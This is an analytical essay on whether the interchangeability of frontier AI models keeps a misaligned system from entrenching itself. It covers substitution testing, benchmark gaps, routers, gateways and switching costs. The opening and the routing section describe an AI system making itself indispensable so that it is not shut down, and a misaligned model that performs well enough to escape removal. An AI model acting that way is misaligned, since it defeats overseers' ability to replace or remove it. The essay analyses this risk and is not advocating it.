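# Does the interchangeability of frontier AI models prevent an AI system from making itself indispensable?

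## Checking that another model can do the same work

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Some AI safety writers worry that such a system could avoid being switched off by making people depend on it. Entrenchment is a state in which removing an AI system would cost so much that people keep it even when they have reason to remove it. It is deliberate if the system itself brings it about in order not to be removed. One objection to this worry is that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, are becoming interchangeable. If users can replace any one of them with another, none can become indispensable.

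The objection holds only if at least one other model could take over the work at a loss the user would accept. Public rankings seem to show that such a model exists, since the leading models are often a point or two apart. The essay *This is why we can't have nice things* argues that a model is a file, which a competitor can match and post online overnight, and that if the AI company Anthropic quietly sent requests for its best model to a server running the Chinese model Kimi, its customers might never know. An organisation can find out whether it would notice such a switch.

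### Running the comparison

The organisation has to compare the models on its own work. To do this, it collects a few hundred tasks that the present model has handled, including the hardest, and gives each one to both models with the same tools and information. Each task needs several runs because a model's results vary between attempts. The people marking the results should not know which model produced them.

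Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, ran a similar test using 11 tasks from its own daily work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Its researchers gave six models one attempt at each task, with about the context a new employee would get. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for the lead. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, struggled even on well-defined tasks. A trial this small can expose a large difference between models, but it cannot establish that two are equal, because almost any two models will look alike on few enough tasks.

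Medical researchers meet the same problem when they test whether a cheaper drug can replace a standard one. They fix in advance the largest loss they would tolerate, then check whether the results exclude anything worse. Suppose an organisation runs 400 tasks and will accept a loss of at most 5 percentage points. The present model succeeds on 360 of them (90%) and the candidate on 352 (88%). Only the present model succeeds on 28 tasks, and only the candidate succeeds on 20. For paired results like these, the standard error of the difference is

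√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where b and c are the two counts of disagreement (28 and 20) and n is the number of tasks. That comes to 1.7 points. The observed loss is 2 points, its one-sided 95% upper limit is about 4.8, and the candidate narrowly passes. With 40 tasks in the same proportions the limit would be about 11 points and the candidate would fail, although neither average had moved.

The 28 tasks deserve as much attention as the 2 points. They make up more than half of the candidate's 48 failures, and the old model succeeded at all of them. Staff have learned to trust the old model on these tasks, so any checks they built around its weak spots do not cover them. An organisation should therefore sort the failures by kind and by harm, and set a separate, tighter limit for the serious ones, because an invented figure in a contract does more damage than a refusal to draft it.

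Settings can also distort the comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. A candidate is also at a disadvantage if it runs on prompts written for its predecessor, and rewriting them is part of the work of switching.

### How far behind the alternatives are

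For most users the nearest substitute is a rival's closed model, meaning one that the provider keeps on its own machines and rents out. These models have similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In Mantell and Stewart's figures for October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 166.

Open-weight models are further behind, but they matter for dependence because no provider can change or withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. Analysts usually measure the gap in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, scored 337 on the scale he used. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached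 that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it had reached 93 days by December 3. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models that day with 368, but users can't tell from the lag when an open model will reach that score, because the lag only describes the past.

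A user who moved from Fable 5.2 to Kimi that day would have gone back, by this measure, to about the level of September 1. An office whose tasks the September models already handled would lose little. A team that defends a network against attackers with the newest tools would lose the advantage it pays for. An organisation that has taken on new work since September because a newer model made it feasible would have to drop that work to switch.

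The estimates also depend on the kind of work. Epoch AI estimates that the lag on its general index has averaged four months since January 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber scale, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), while the leading models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

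*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, pairs open models with closed ones that performed about as well and counts the months between their release dates. For the open model GLM-5.2, the gap was four to seven months, depending on the length of the tasks. On 70 narrow exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it kept pace with that same model up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with a closed model released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it thinks its setup slightly underrated the open models. Still, an organisation that tests a replacement only on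 short tasks may overestimate how well it will do on long ones.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more optimistic. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. If that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, a 4.4-month lag means that they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model is good enough for tasks under eight hours. But the task length it quotes for a leading closed model is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and few organisations would accept that success rate.

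It also matters whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, or the questions can leak into its training data. Artificial Analysis's index showed a similar pattern in October 2026. On October 23, Kimi scored 55 and GPT-6 Astra 53, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Four days later, the firm moved most of the index to private questions or hidden answers, and Kimi scored 46 to GPT-6 Astra's 57. Secrecy may not explain the whole reversal, since the new version also added scientific research tasks, at which open models do badly. Still, someone who had picked Kimi as a stand-in because of the first ranking would have had reason to reconsider within the week, though neither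 model had changed.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

An overall score averages many abilities, so two models can have the same score but different strengths. Artificial Analysis's index contains nine tests. At its October relaunch, Claude Opus 5.5 led three of them, and five other models led the remaining six between them.

The models differ most in what they do when they don't know something. One of the nine tests asks factual questions and records how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November. Argon scored noticeably lower than the others overall, but Carbon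 and Opus 5.5 had overall scores of 60 and 59 in November.

Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, got about 5% wrong and declined the rest. A model that knew exactly as much but guessed at the same rate as Opus 5.5 would get 21% wrong. If a firm whose staff had grown used to believing every answer replaced Carbon with such a model, it would get about four times as many wrong answers. Accuracy would stay at 58%, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

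A new model from the same provider can also do some work worse than the one it replaces. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher overall than GPT-6 Astra, but its guessing rate rose from 50% to 59%. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol also scored higher overall than its predecessor, but it lost 14 points on a test of questions about code because it left out key facts more often. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review, found that user feedback on the new Astra was mostly negative, although the model ranked second in the world. It solved very hard problems but misjudged what people wanted from it. The review relies on one commentator's sample of opinion, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do on making the models pleasant to work with.

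Many companies host open-weight models and sell access to them, and the same model can perform differently from one host to another. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured what customers received from these hosts in the last quarter of 2025. Listed prices tended to be similar, but speed, the length of text a host accepted, supported request formats and error reporting varied enough to change how an application performed. Choosing among hosts raised the average output speed of one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, by about 90% over its developer's own service. The researchers work for the company that runs AI Ping, the service that supplied the data. They did not test whether the hosts' answers were equally good, which matters because hosts can compress or otherwise alter a model without changing its name. An organisation checking whether another model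 can do the same work should therefore test it on the service it would buy.

### What buyers choose

Buyers' behaviour also suggests that cheaper open models were not full substitutes for closed ones. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many providers' models from one account, closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens (the fragments of text by which providers meter use) between May and September 2025, even though they cost several times as much as open models.

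Some buyers were certainly paying for ability. The newsletter Interconnects describes many people, including its author, who still pay for the most intelligent model because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. Others may have been paying for more than the model itself. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) argues that customers often buy a whole service, including distribution, contractual trust and serving capacity, and that these protect the large American companies even when comparable weights are free. Buying out of habit would also produce the same 80%, so that figure can't distinguish between these motives, and only paying for ability is evidence that no substitute exists.

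By August 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight. So its users could switch models, and within a year many of them evidently did. This is good evidence for the objection as it applies to those users, but they are unusual because someone who reaches models through a marketplace has already arranged to be able to change them. The figures exclude banks with direct contracts, companies that get their models through a cloud provider, people who use chatbot apps, and anyone who runs an open model on their own machines.

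Tokens are also a poor measure of work, because cheap models attract bulk jobs and some models are wordier than others. According to Taboga, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, used about 130 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, while the median for other models was 63 million. A model that wordy can double its share of the traffic without doing more work.

Rival models also need enough capacity to serve the customers who switch to them. After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity to run the model. One firm that leaves a large provider will find room elsewhere. If all of that provider's customers had to leave in the same week, many would have to wait for access, even though the rival models would be as capable as before.

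### Models that outsiders cannot buy

All the comparisons so far use models that outsiders can rent or download. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, and this is the most serious limit on the claim that a substitute exists. Raschka measures lags only from public release, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true lag between open models and the frontier is therefore at least as long as the published one, and outsiders cannot measure how much longer it may be.

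The wait for public access to a new model is sometimes short. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30, 2026 and to the public on October 13. The wait was longer for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own and released only to selected defenders. A comparable open-weight model arrived about five months later, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic. Buyers had a close alternative in the meantime because GPT-5.5, which scored within three points of Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber scale, also came out in April, but that timing was luck and no user could have planned on it.

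The organisation most likely to depend on an unreleased model is the laboratory that built it. If the model writes the laboratory's code and runs its experiments, the laboratory cannot buy an equivalent from a rival that also withholds its best model. It could fall back on its own previous model or a rival's public one, and only the laboratory can test how much it would lose by doing so.

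## Connecting an application to several vendors

A substitute model helps only if the organisation's software can call it and use its output. The work required depends on how many parts of the software are written for one particular provider.

### The path of a request

At an insurer that uses AI to help settle claims, a claims handler might open a file in the application and ask whether the policy covers a burst pipe. The harness, which is the code around the model, turns the question into a request by adding standing instructions, the policy documents and a list of tools the model may use, such as a search of past claims. A router, which is software that chooses among models, selects the one that will answer. A gateway, which is software between the application and the providers, checks that the department has money left in its budget, logs the request and converts it to the format the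 chosen provider accepts. The provider runs the model and returns either an answer or a call to one of the tools. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool and sends the result back for another round.

Many products combine the gateway and the router. A small firm may have neither, in which case its harness calls one provider directly, and switching providers means editing every such call in the code. With a gateway, the switch can be a one-line change in a settings file. The new model will then receive the request, but its answer may still not suit a harness written for the old model.

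### What the standards carry across

Several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a developer who uses OpenAI's software library can reach Claude by changing the web address, the access key and the model's name. Ordinary text and basic tool calls then work as before.

Anthropic's compatibility layer also ignores the "strict" setting for tool calls in OpenAI's format, so a call may not match the form that the tool expects. For example, the insurer's payment tool could receive a phrase when it needs a plain number. The layer ignores the settings for output format and reasoning effort as well, drops audio, doesn't return the model's reasoning, and moves any instructions from the middle of a conversation to the start. It does most of this without an error message, so a developer could conclude that the switch had worked. Anthropic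 recommends the layer mainly for testing and comparing models, and its own request format can guarantee the form of tool calls.

A good gateway prevents some of these losses by translating each setting into the provider's equivalent. LiteLLM, a gateway that organisations can run themselves, converts OpenAI's output-format setting into Anthropic's. Settings can also be lost when an application uses other models through an Anthropic-style interface. Modular, which makes software for running models, warns that those models may ignore or reject caching, extended reasoning and some tool options.

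The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how AI applications connect to tools. The owner of a tool writes a small program that lists the tool's functions, with a name, a plain-language description and the required inputs for each function. The harness fetches the list, shows it to the model and passes the model's calls back to the program. An insurer that has connected its claims database this way can keep the connection when it changes models. Anthropic's rivals also support the protocol. Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* describes how Google led part of its redesign. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's software kits at more than 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year.

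According to the official overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026), each application decides how to use its model and what context to give it. Two models given the same tool description can therefore differ in when they call the tool or what they do after it fails. The July 2026 version also began to phase out sampling, a feature that let a tool use whichever model the application was using. The overview now advises toolmakers who need a model to connect directly to a provider. An organisation could therefore replace the model in its own application and still depend on the old one inside someone else's tool.

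### What the provider keeps between requests

In a long conversation, the model has to process the whole history at every turn. Providers cache the intermediate results to save work, and they charge less for text they have already processed. Another model can't use that cache, so if one takes over, its provider bills the entire history at the full rate, as *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) sets out in its cost model.

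Switching to a cheaper model mid-task can cost more at first, because the new model has no cache of the history. Suppose the history is 100,000 tokens long. The strong model charges $5 per million new tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones, and the cheap model charges a fifth of each price. On the next turn, processing the history costs 5 cents with the strong model and 10 cents with the cheap one. After that, the cheap model can use its own cache for 1 cent a turn, which saves 4 cents each time, so the switch saves money overall only if the task lasts at least two more turns.

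*Switchcraft* (2026) replayed conversations between models and tools, and found that caching cut the estimated cost of choosing a model afresh at every turn by 64.7%. Yet *TurnCost* (2026) names three published routers that leave lost caching out of their cost figures, so the savings they report on long tasks may be too high. The saving from caching also depends on how the harness arranges its prompts. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) compared OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over more than 500 agent sessions, and found that caching everything could even slow responses.

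Caches are short-lived, so they discourage switching models in the middle of a task but barely affect a permanent replacement. Stored memory is a bigger obstacle to permanent replacement. If a provider holds the insurer's past conversations and uploaded files, a rival's model starts without them, even if both providers use the same request format. The insurer can avoid this by keeping the records in its own database and having the harness supply whatever the model needs.

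### How a router chooses

A router first predicts how likely each model is to succeed on the request. A simple way is to find the past requests that most resemble the new one and count how often each model got them right. The router then weighs that chance against the price. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, use the score

(1 − λ)p − λc

where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) expresses how much the buyer cares about cost. At λ = 0 only success counts, and at λ = 1 only cost does. The router picks the model with the highest score.

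Delay can matter as much as price. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with similar accuracy and cost on one test, but one took about 262 seconds and the other 32. A claims handler with a customer on the phone would want the router to penalize slow models, but the researchers knew of no published method that weighs accuracy, cost and delay together.

Once the answer arrives, the software can check its format, run any code it contains, or ask another model to grade it. The software sends the request to a stronger model if the answer fails, or to a different provider if the first one is down. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) uses "routing" only for choosing a model before any has answered, and "cascading" for trying a cheap model first and switching to a stronger one if the result looks poor.

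FrugalGPT, a 2023 system by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, sent each query to cheaper models first and to more expensive ones only if needed. In 2024, Ong and colleagues published RouteLLM, which chose between one strong and one weak model before either had answered. They trained it on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers to predict when people would prefer the strong model's answer.

### A worked example

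Suppose the insurer sends 1,000 requests, 700 easy and 300 hard. The strong model costs $0.10 per request and succeeds on 95% of each kind. The cheap model costs $0.01 per request and succeeds on 90% of the easy requests and 50% of the hard ones.

| Arrangement | Cost | Easy requests solved | Hard requests solved | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model only | $100 | 665 | 285 | 950 |
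| Easy to cheap, hard to strong | $37 | 630 | 285 | 915 |
| Cheap model only | $10 | 630 | 150 | 780 |

Routing by difficulty saves $63 but produces 35 fewer successes. The strong model now handles 30% of the requests, so a manager who looked only at traffic might consider it a minor supplier. If it becomes unavailable and there is no comparable replacement, successes on hard requests fall from 285 to 150, and total failures rise from 85 to 220.

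Whether the insurer can accept that loss depends on how much a failed request costs. On hard requests, the strong model costs $27 more than the cheap one and solves 135 more, which is 20 cents for each extra success. If a failed request takes up ten minutes of a claims handler's time, the strong model is well worth its price and the insurer will be worse off without it. On easy requests, each extra success would cost $1.80, which is why the router sends those to the cheap model.

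If a second strong model solved 93% of the hard requests, the insurer would lose only six successes by removing the first. The insurer should therefore compare the two models on the requests the router now sends to the first, rather than on all 1,000.

The strong model's share also depends on the buyer's settings. If the strong model costs 1 and the cheap one costs 0.1, the formula sends hard requests to the strong model and easy ones to the cheap model for any λ between about 0.05 and 0.33. If the insurer raises λ from 0.30 to 0.35 to save money, the strong model's share drops from 30% to zero, even though the model is as good as before and the hard requests still need it.

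A cascade would do better than routing here if the insurer could spot every wrong answer. The cheap model would process all 1,000 requests for $10, and the strong model would retry the 220 failures for $22, giving at least 950 successes for $32. But the insurer has no list of correct claims decisions to check against, and any wrong answer it misses would never reach the strong model.

### How well routers work

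The example assumes that the router can tell hard requests from easy ones, and recent evaluations suggest that most routers do this badly. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten routing methods in January 2026. In the tests with 13 flagship models, the best methods were up to 4% more accurate than the best single model, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others did worse than using that model for every request. OpenRouter's automatic router scored 24.7% lower, though it drew on a different set of models.

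A router that always picked the right model could do far better. For the benchmark's smaller models, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores of 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for a perfect choice. Much of the shortfall comes from requests that only a few models can answer, which are also the requests on which a model is hardest to replace. When at most three of the 20 small models were right, two of the leading routers picked a correct one only about a quarter of the time.

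Better engineering has not closed the gap between routers and a perfect choice of model so far. Lu and colleagues compared 21 routers on five benchmarks and found the top five within about 0.2 points of one another on average. Even the best setups were 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect choice. Training on ten times as much data and using larger, more fully trained models to read the requests together added 1.24 points. The researchers think routers mostly learn which models are good in general and little about which will succeed on a particular request.

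Commercial routers have the same weakness. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six of them in 14 settings. None beat a random pick between two well-chosen models at the same cost, and some were more than 10 points worse. In the insurer's case, a random pick that also cost $37 would send 30% of all requests to the strong model and solve 831 requests in total. The other 84 successes in the table come entirely from recognising the hard requests.

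The same test gives a reason to worry less about losing the strong model. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 percentage points less accurate than Claude Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so removing Opus 5 from that pair would mean about 16 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions. Opus 5 led by 7.2 points on the hardest quarter of the questions, but the margin of error was 7.6 points, so it is unclear how much more it mattered there. The researchers, who work for the company Fastino Labs, tested only single benchmark questions, which may not resemble real requests. The gap between models can be wider on long tasks, as AISI found with its simulated network attack.

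### Several vendors, or a spare

Many large companies already use several vendors. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at 100 large companies for the venture capital firm a16z and found that 81% used three or more model families (a family is one provider's related models), up from 68% less than a year earlier. The 81% includes companies that were only testing some of the models. The firm did not choose the respondents at random, and it warns that they may be ahead of other companies in adopting AI. It also discloses that it invests in OpenAI.

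More importantly, the companies tended to use different models for different jobs. OpenAI led in chatbots, customer support and searching company knowledge, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. A company that follows this pattern has three vendors but may have no backup for any of its tasks. If it has to drop the model it uses for coding, it could try the one it uses for customer support, but it may never have tested that model on its code.

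Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of becoming unusable in a given year, independently of the others. A company that relies on three vendors for three different tasks has a 14% chance of losing the model behind at least one of them (1 − 0.95³). If two vendors can each do the same task, the company has a 0.25% chance of losing both. The second figure depends heavily on independence, which fails if one fault or government order affects both vendors.

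A spare model is a usable substitute if it has passed the comparison on the same task, with prompts rewritten for it and the real tools connected. The organisation also needs a contract that covers the extra volume. It should send the spare some live requests every week, because an unused connection can break without anyone noticing. A buyer that moves to several models has a usable spare only for the tasks on which it has done this work.

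### Whether routing prevents entrenchment

Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, writes that routing turns models into interchangeable commodities, and describes reaching a DeepSeek model through one router in under 30 seconds. OpenRouter (2026) hopes for a market in which no model becomes "the default by inertia". The a16z survey found this inertia at many companies, which still ran older OpenAI models because they had adopted them early and the models worked well enough. It also reported that switching costs were rising. A router chooses a model for every request, so it can stop using one that falls behind without anyone having to argue for its removal.

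But a router can also make it harder to adopt a new model. Routers often learn from records of past requests, and each record covers only the model that answered. A new model has no records, so the organisation has to test it separately or send it some trial traffic. Moslem and Kelleher describe statistical corrections for the bias in these records, and they note that some routers need retraining before they can use a new model. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) found that as the budget grows, learned routers choose expensive models too often, even where a cheaper one would do as well. This makes the expensive models look more necessary than they are.

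Routing is also the wrong safeguard when an organisation wants to remove a model for a reason other than performance. A misaligned system that did its visible work well would score well, so the router would keep sending it requests. An administrator can still block it at the gateway in a minute, but the hard requests will then be handled well only if another available model is capable of them, which routing can't ensure.

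Not every router lets users switch providers. The leading laboratories have their own model pickers, but a picker that offers only one company's models lets users switch only among those models.

When an organisation routes requests across several providers, much of its dependence moves to the gateway that does the routing. A gateway may hold the access keys, the spending limits, the safety filters, the logs and the rules for what to do when a model fails. If it goes down, every model behind it becomes unreachable, including the backups. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, uses "choke point" for any place where one party decides what a customer pays and what it can use. Messer, who founds technology companies, compares the risk to that of Oracle's database. Oracle's standard commands worked with any rival's product, but companies wrote decades of business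 rules in Oracle's own extension and had to rewrite them in order to leave.

OpenRouter shows how large a gateway can grow. Its weekly traffic rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, according to He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Economics for LLM Agents*. By August it was handling more than 10 trillion a day for over 10 million developers and companies. On August 19 the payments company Stripe confirmed that it had agreed to buy OpenRouter. Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, cites press reports that put the price at $7.5 billion and at more than $8 billion. Investors had valued the company at about $1.3 billion earlier in the year. OpenRouter promised that its routing would stay neutral and that customers' connections would not change. Those customers had chosen a gateway partly to avoid depending on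 one company, but they had no say in who would own it.

Still, a gateway may be easier to replace than a frontier model. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* that OpenRouter's business could become a commodity, and Meta is reportedly building a rival. The part that chooses the model is replaceable too, since Lu and colleagues found that a simple method, looking up similar past requests, was one of the two best on all five benchmarks. The logs, keys and rules are harder to move. An organisation can protect itself by keeping copies of them elsewhere, holding accounts directly with at least two providers, and regularly sending some requests straight to those providers to check that it can still bypass the gateway.

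Most gateways are ordinary software with no aims, so this dependence does not directly benefit a misaligned AI system. Some routers, however, are language models. One method in *LLMRouterBench* trains a small language model to assign requests. If an organisation gives this job to a more capable model, that model decides how much work its possible replacements receive, and the organisation should be able to remove it as well.

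## Estimating what a switch costs

An organisation that has tested and connected a substitute still faces switching costs. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), the standard survey of these costs, defines a switching cost as an investment that a buyer has made for one seller and would have to repeat for another. The investment may be equipment, a working relationship or the time it took to learn the product.

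Their simplest model has two sellers and two years. Suppose either seller spends $100 a year to supply a service, and changing sellers costs the buyer $20. In the second year the rival can't profitably charge less than $100, so leaving would cost the buyer $120, and the current seller can charge almost that much without losing the sale. Similarly, the buyer will put up with a product that is up to $20 worse. The switching cost of an AI model therefore determines how much worse than its rivals it can be before its user has a reason to drop it.

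Some of these costs arise only the first time an organisation switches. Once it has written and tested prompts for a second model, it can move between the two fairly cheaply, which is the main benefit of keeping a spare in use. Other costs, such as filling a new provider's cache, recur with every move. Even the one-off work loses its value when a provider retires the model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happens about every 12 months at Verint, which sells software to call centres, and affects every product built on the retired model.

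### The parts of the bill

People expect to rewrite prompts when they switch models, but the amount of work varies a great deal. Tursio sells search software that turns questions into database queries, and it calls language models an average of 33 times to answer one question. Its engineers wrote its prompts for GPT-4-32k, and the prompts passed every test on that model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same prompts passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and left out steps that the old model had inferred, such as sorting the results when a user asked how something had changed "over time". With rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

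Verint had less trouble with its prompts when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions in about 5.3 million chats a month. Casey and colleagues found that the old prompt worked "surprisingly well" on other models. They tried three ways of adapting it to one candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and none was clearly better than the unchanged prompt.

Verint spent most of its effort choosing and testing models. In internal vetting, it ruled out many over bias, licensing, the location of customers' data or the cost of hosting. It then rejected two of OpenAI's open-weight models because they couldn't keep to the output format the product needed. None of the five finalists could both serve every region and process files, so the company replaced one model with two. The new models answered at least as well as the old one, responded faster and cost less. Some users face a further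 round of approval, and armed forces may have to certify the whole system again.

A company that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on the company's own examples, has to do so again with each new model. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for an agent that helps shoppers. Ren Zhang, PayPal's head of AI product, told the technology news outlet VentureBeat that the company later decided to do less fine-tuning, partly because it takes a specialist team and "you have to now fine-tune again with the new model".

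Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured how the work grows with the complexity of the application. He searched GitHub for changes that developers made because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired a model. The median change added 6 lines of code in applications that only sent prompts, 63 in those where the model used tools, 155 in those that searched stored documents, and 693 in those with a fine-tuned model. Prompt-only applications made up 78% of the total, so the typical switch in his data was small.

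Line counts don't include testing, though, and many of these developers seem to have done little of it. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, a set of tests that checks whether things that used to work still do. A developer who changes six lines and tests nothing has put little effort into the switch, but it may cause more trouble for his users later.

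Lindy, a startup that sells AI assistants for email and calendars, shows what careful testing involves. Its founder told NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Anthropic's models cost the company more than its payroll, and that DeepSeek-V4 was ten times cheaper. *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, Škvorc's post on the company's engineering blog, reports that the first candidate, Kimi K2.5, passed the company's own tests but then failed with real users. So Lindy moved its traffic to DeepSeek in small steps and watched whether customers kept using the product, because people who find an assistant slightly worse may leave without complaining. Checking this takes at least a few weeks. Škvorc calls the transfer of traffic "plumbing" and says the real work was establishing that the move was safe.

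The effects on staff and on quality are the hardest to estimate. Staff have to learn what the new model gets wrong, and until they do, they won't know which answers to check. The work may also get worse, temporarily or permanently. AT&T accepted a permanent loss of quality when it moved work from Claude to open models. The move cut its AI bill by 56% and lowered measured quality by 2%, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

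### What companies report

In October 2026 VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. It asked whether, in the past 12 months, their company had replaced the model in a production system (one that customers or staff already used) while keeping the rest of the application. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% said yes. The other figures are percentages of those who said yes.

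| Answer | Share of those who had replaced a model |
|---|---|
| A few weeks or more of engineering beyond changing the model | 70% |
| More than a month (included in the 70%) | 36% |
| Almost no effort | 13% |
| New model did as well or better | 55% |
| Company had to rework the application or go back to the old model | 45% |

In this survey, nearly half of the companies replaced a working model within a year, so production models can be replaced. But only about one in eight of these replacements was nearly as simple as the settings change that gateway vendors describe, and about a fifth of all respondents (45% of 47%) worked at a company where the swap needed rework or a rollback.

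The survey probably understates the difficulty of leaving a provider. Its question covered any replacement, so moving to the same company's next version counted the same as moving to a rival. In Kim's data, only 8% of the developers who named a new model had changed provider, while another 16% had added a second provider and kept the first. Companies that worked out what a swap would take and gave up are also missing from the table, since they are among the 53% who did not report a swap. The survey also counted only engineering time, not the hours other staff spend adapting.

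VentureBeat did not ask which parts of the application needed rework. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-management company Box, told the outlet that the harness affects results more than the choice among frontier models does, because those models are all very good. Box now tests models and harnesses in pairs. If Kus is right, the objection is correct that the models are close substitutes, and the cost of switching comes largely from the software that engineers have tailored to one of them. Sudhanshu Bist, an executive at the freelance marketplace Upwork, said that he would let one model finish a coding exercise that another had begun, but that in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model".

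### Moving memory and history

An AI agent that has worked for a company for a year has a record of decisions, preferences and unfinished tasks. Whether a new model can use that record depends on how the agent stored it.

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this with 48 invented histories and 160 questions about each. They used two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model condensed the histories into free-form notes and also filled in a database with fixed fields. Both models then answered the questions from both sets of records.

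Handing over the database changed accuracy by about a tenth of a point at most, but handing over the notes had a much larger effect. Qwen answered 47.2% of the questions correctly from its own notes but 33.9% from Llama's, a loss of 13.3 points. Llama improved from 37.6% with its own notes to 47.5% with Qwen's. A company that replaced Llama with Qwen and kept the old notes would therefore have seen accuracy fall from 37.6% to 33.9%, even though Qwen was more accurate when each model used its own notes. The company might well have blamed Qwen and switched back.

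Llama had left more out when it wrote the notes. About 80% of the notes' shortfall came from the writing stage, and no later model can recover a fact from notes that omit it. When Goyal and Ray had a model rewrite the inherited notes without the original history, the rewritten notes never gave 90% of the accuracy that the new model got from its own notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama never did, because it ran out of room for its output. The histories were artificial and the models small, so the percentages won't carry over to a frontier model, but the advice to keep the raw records still applies because summaries lose information.

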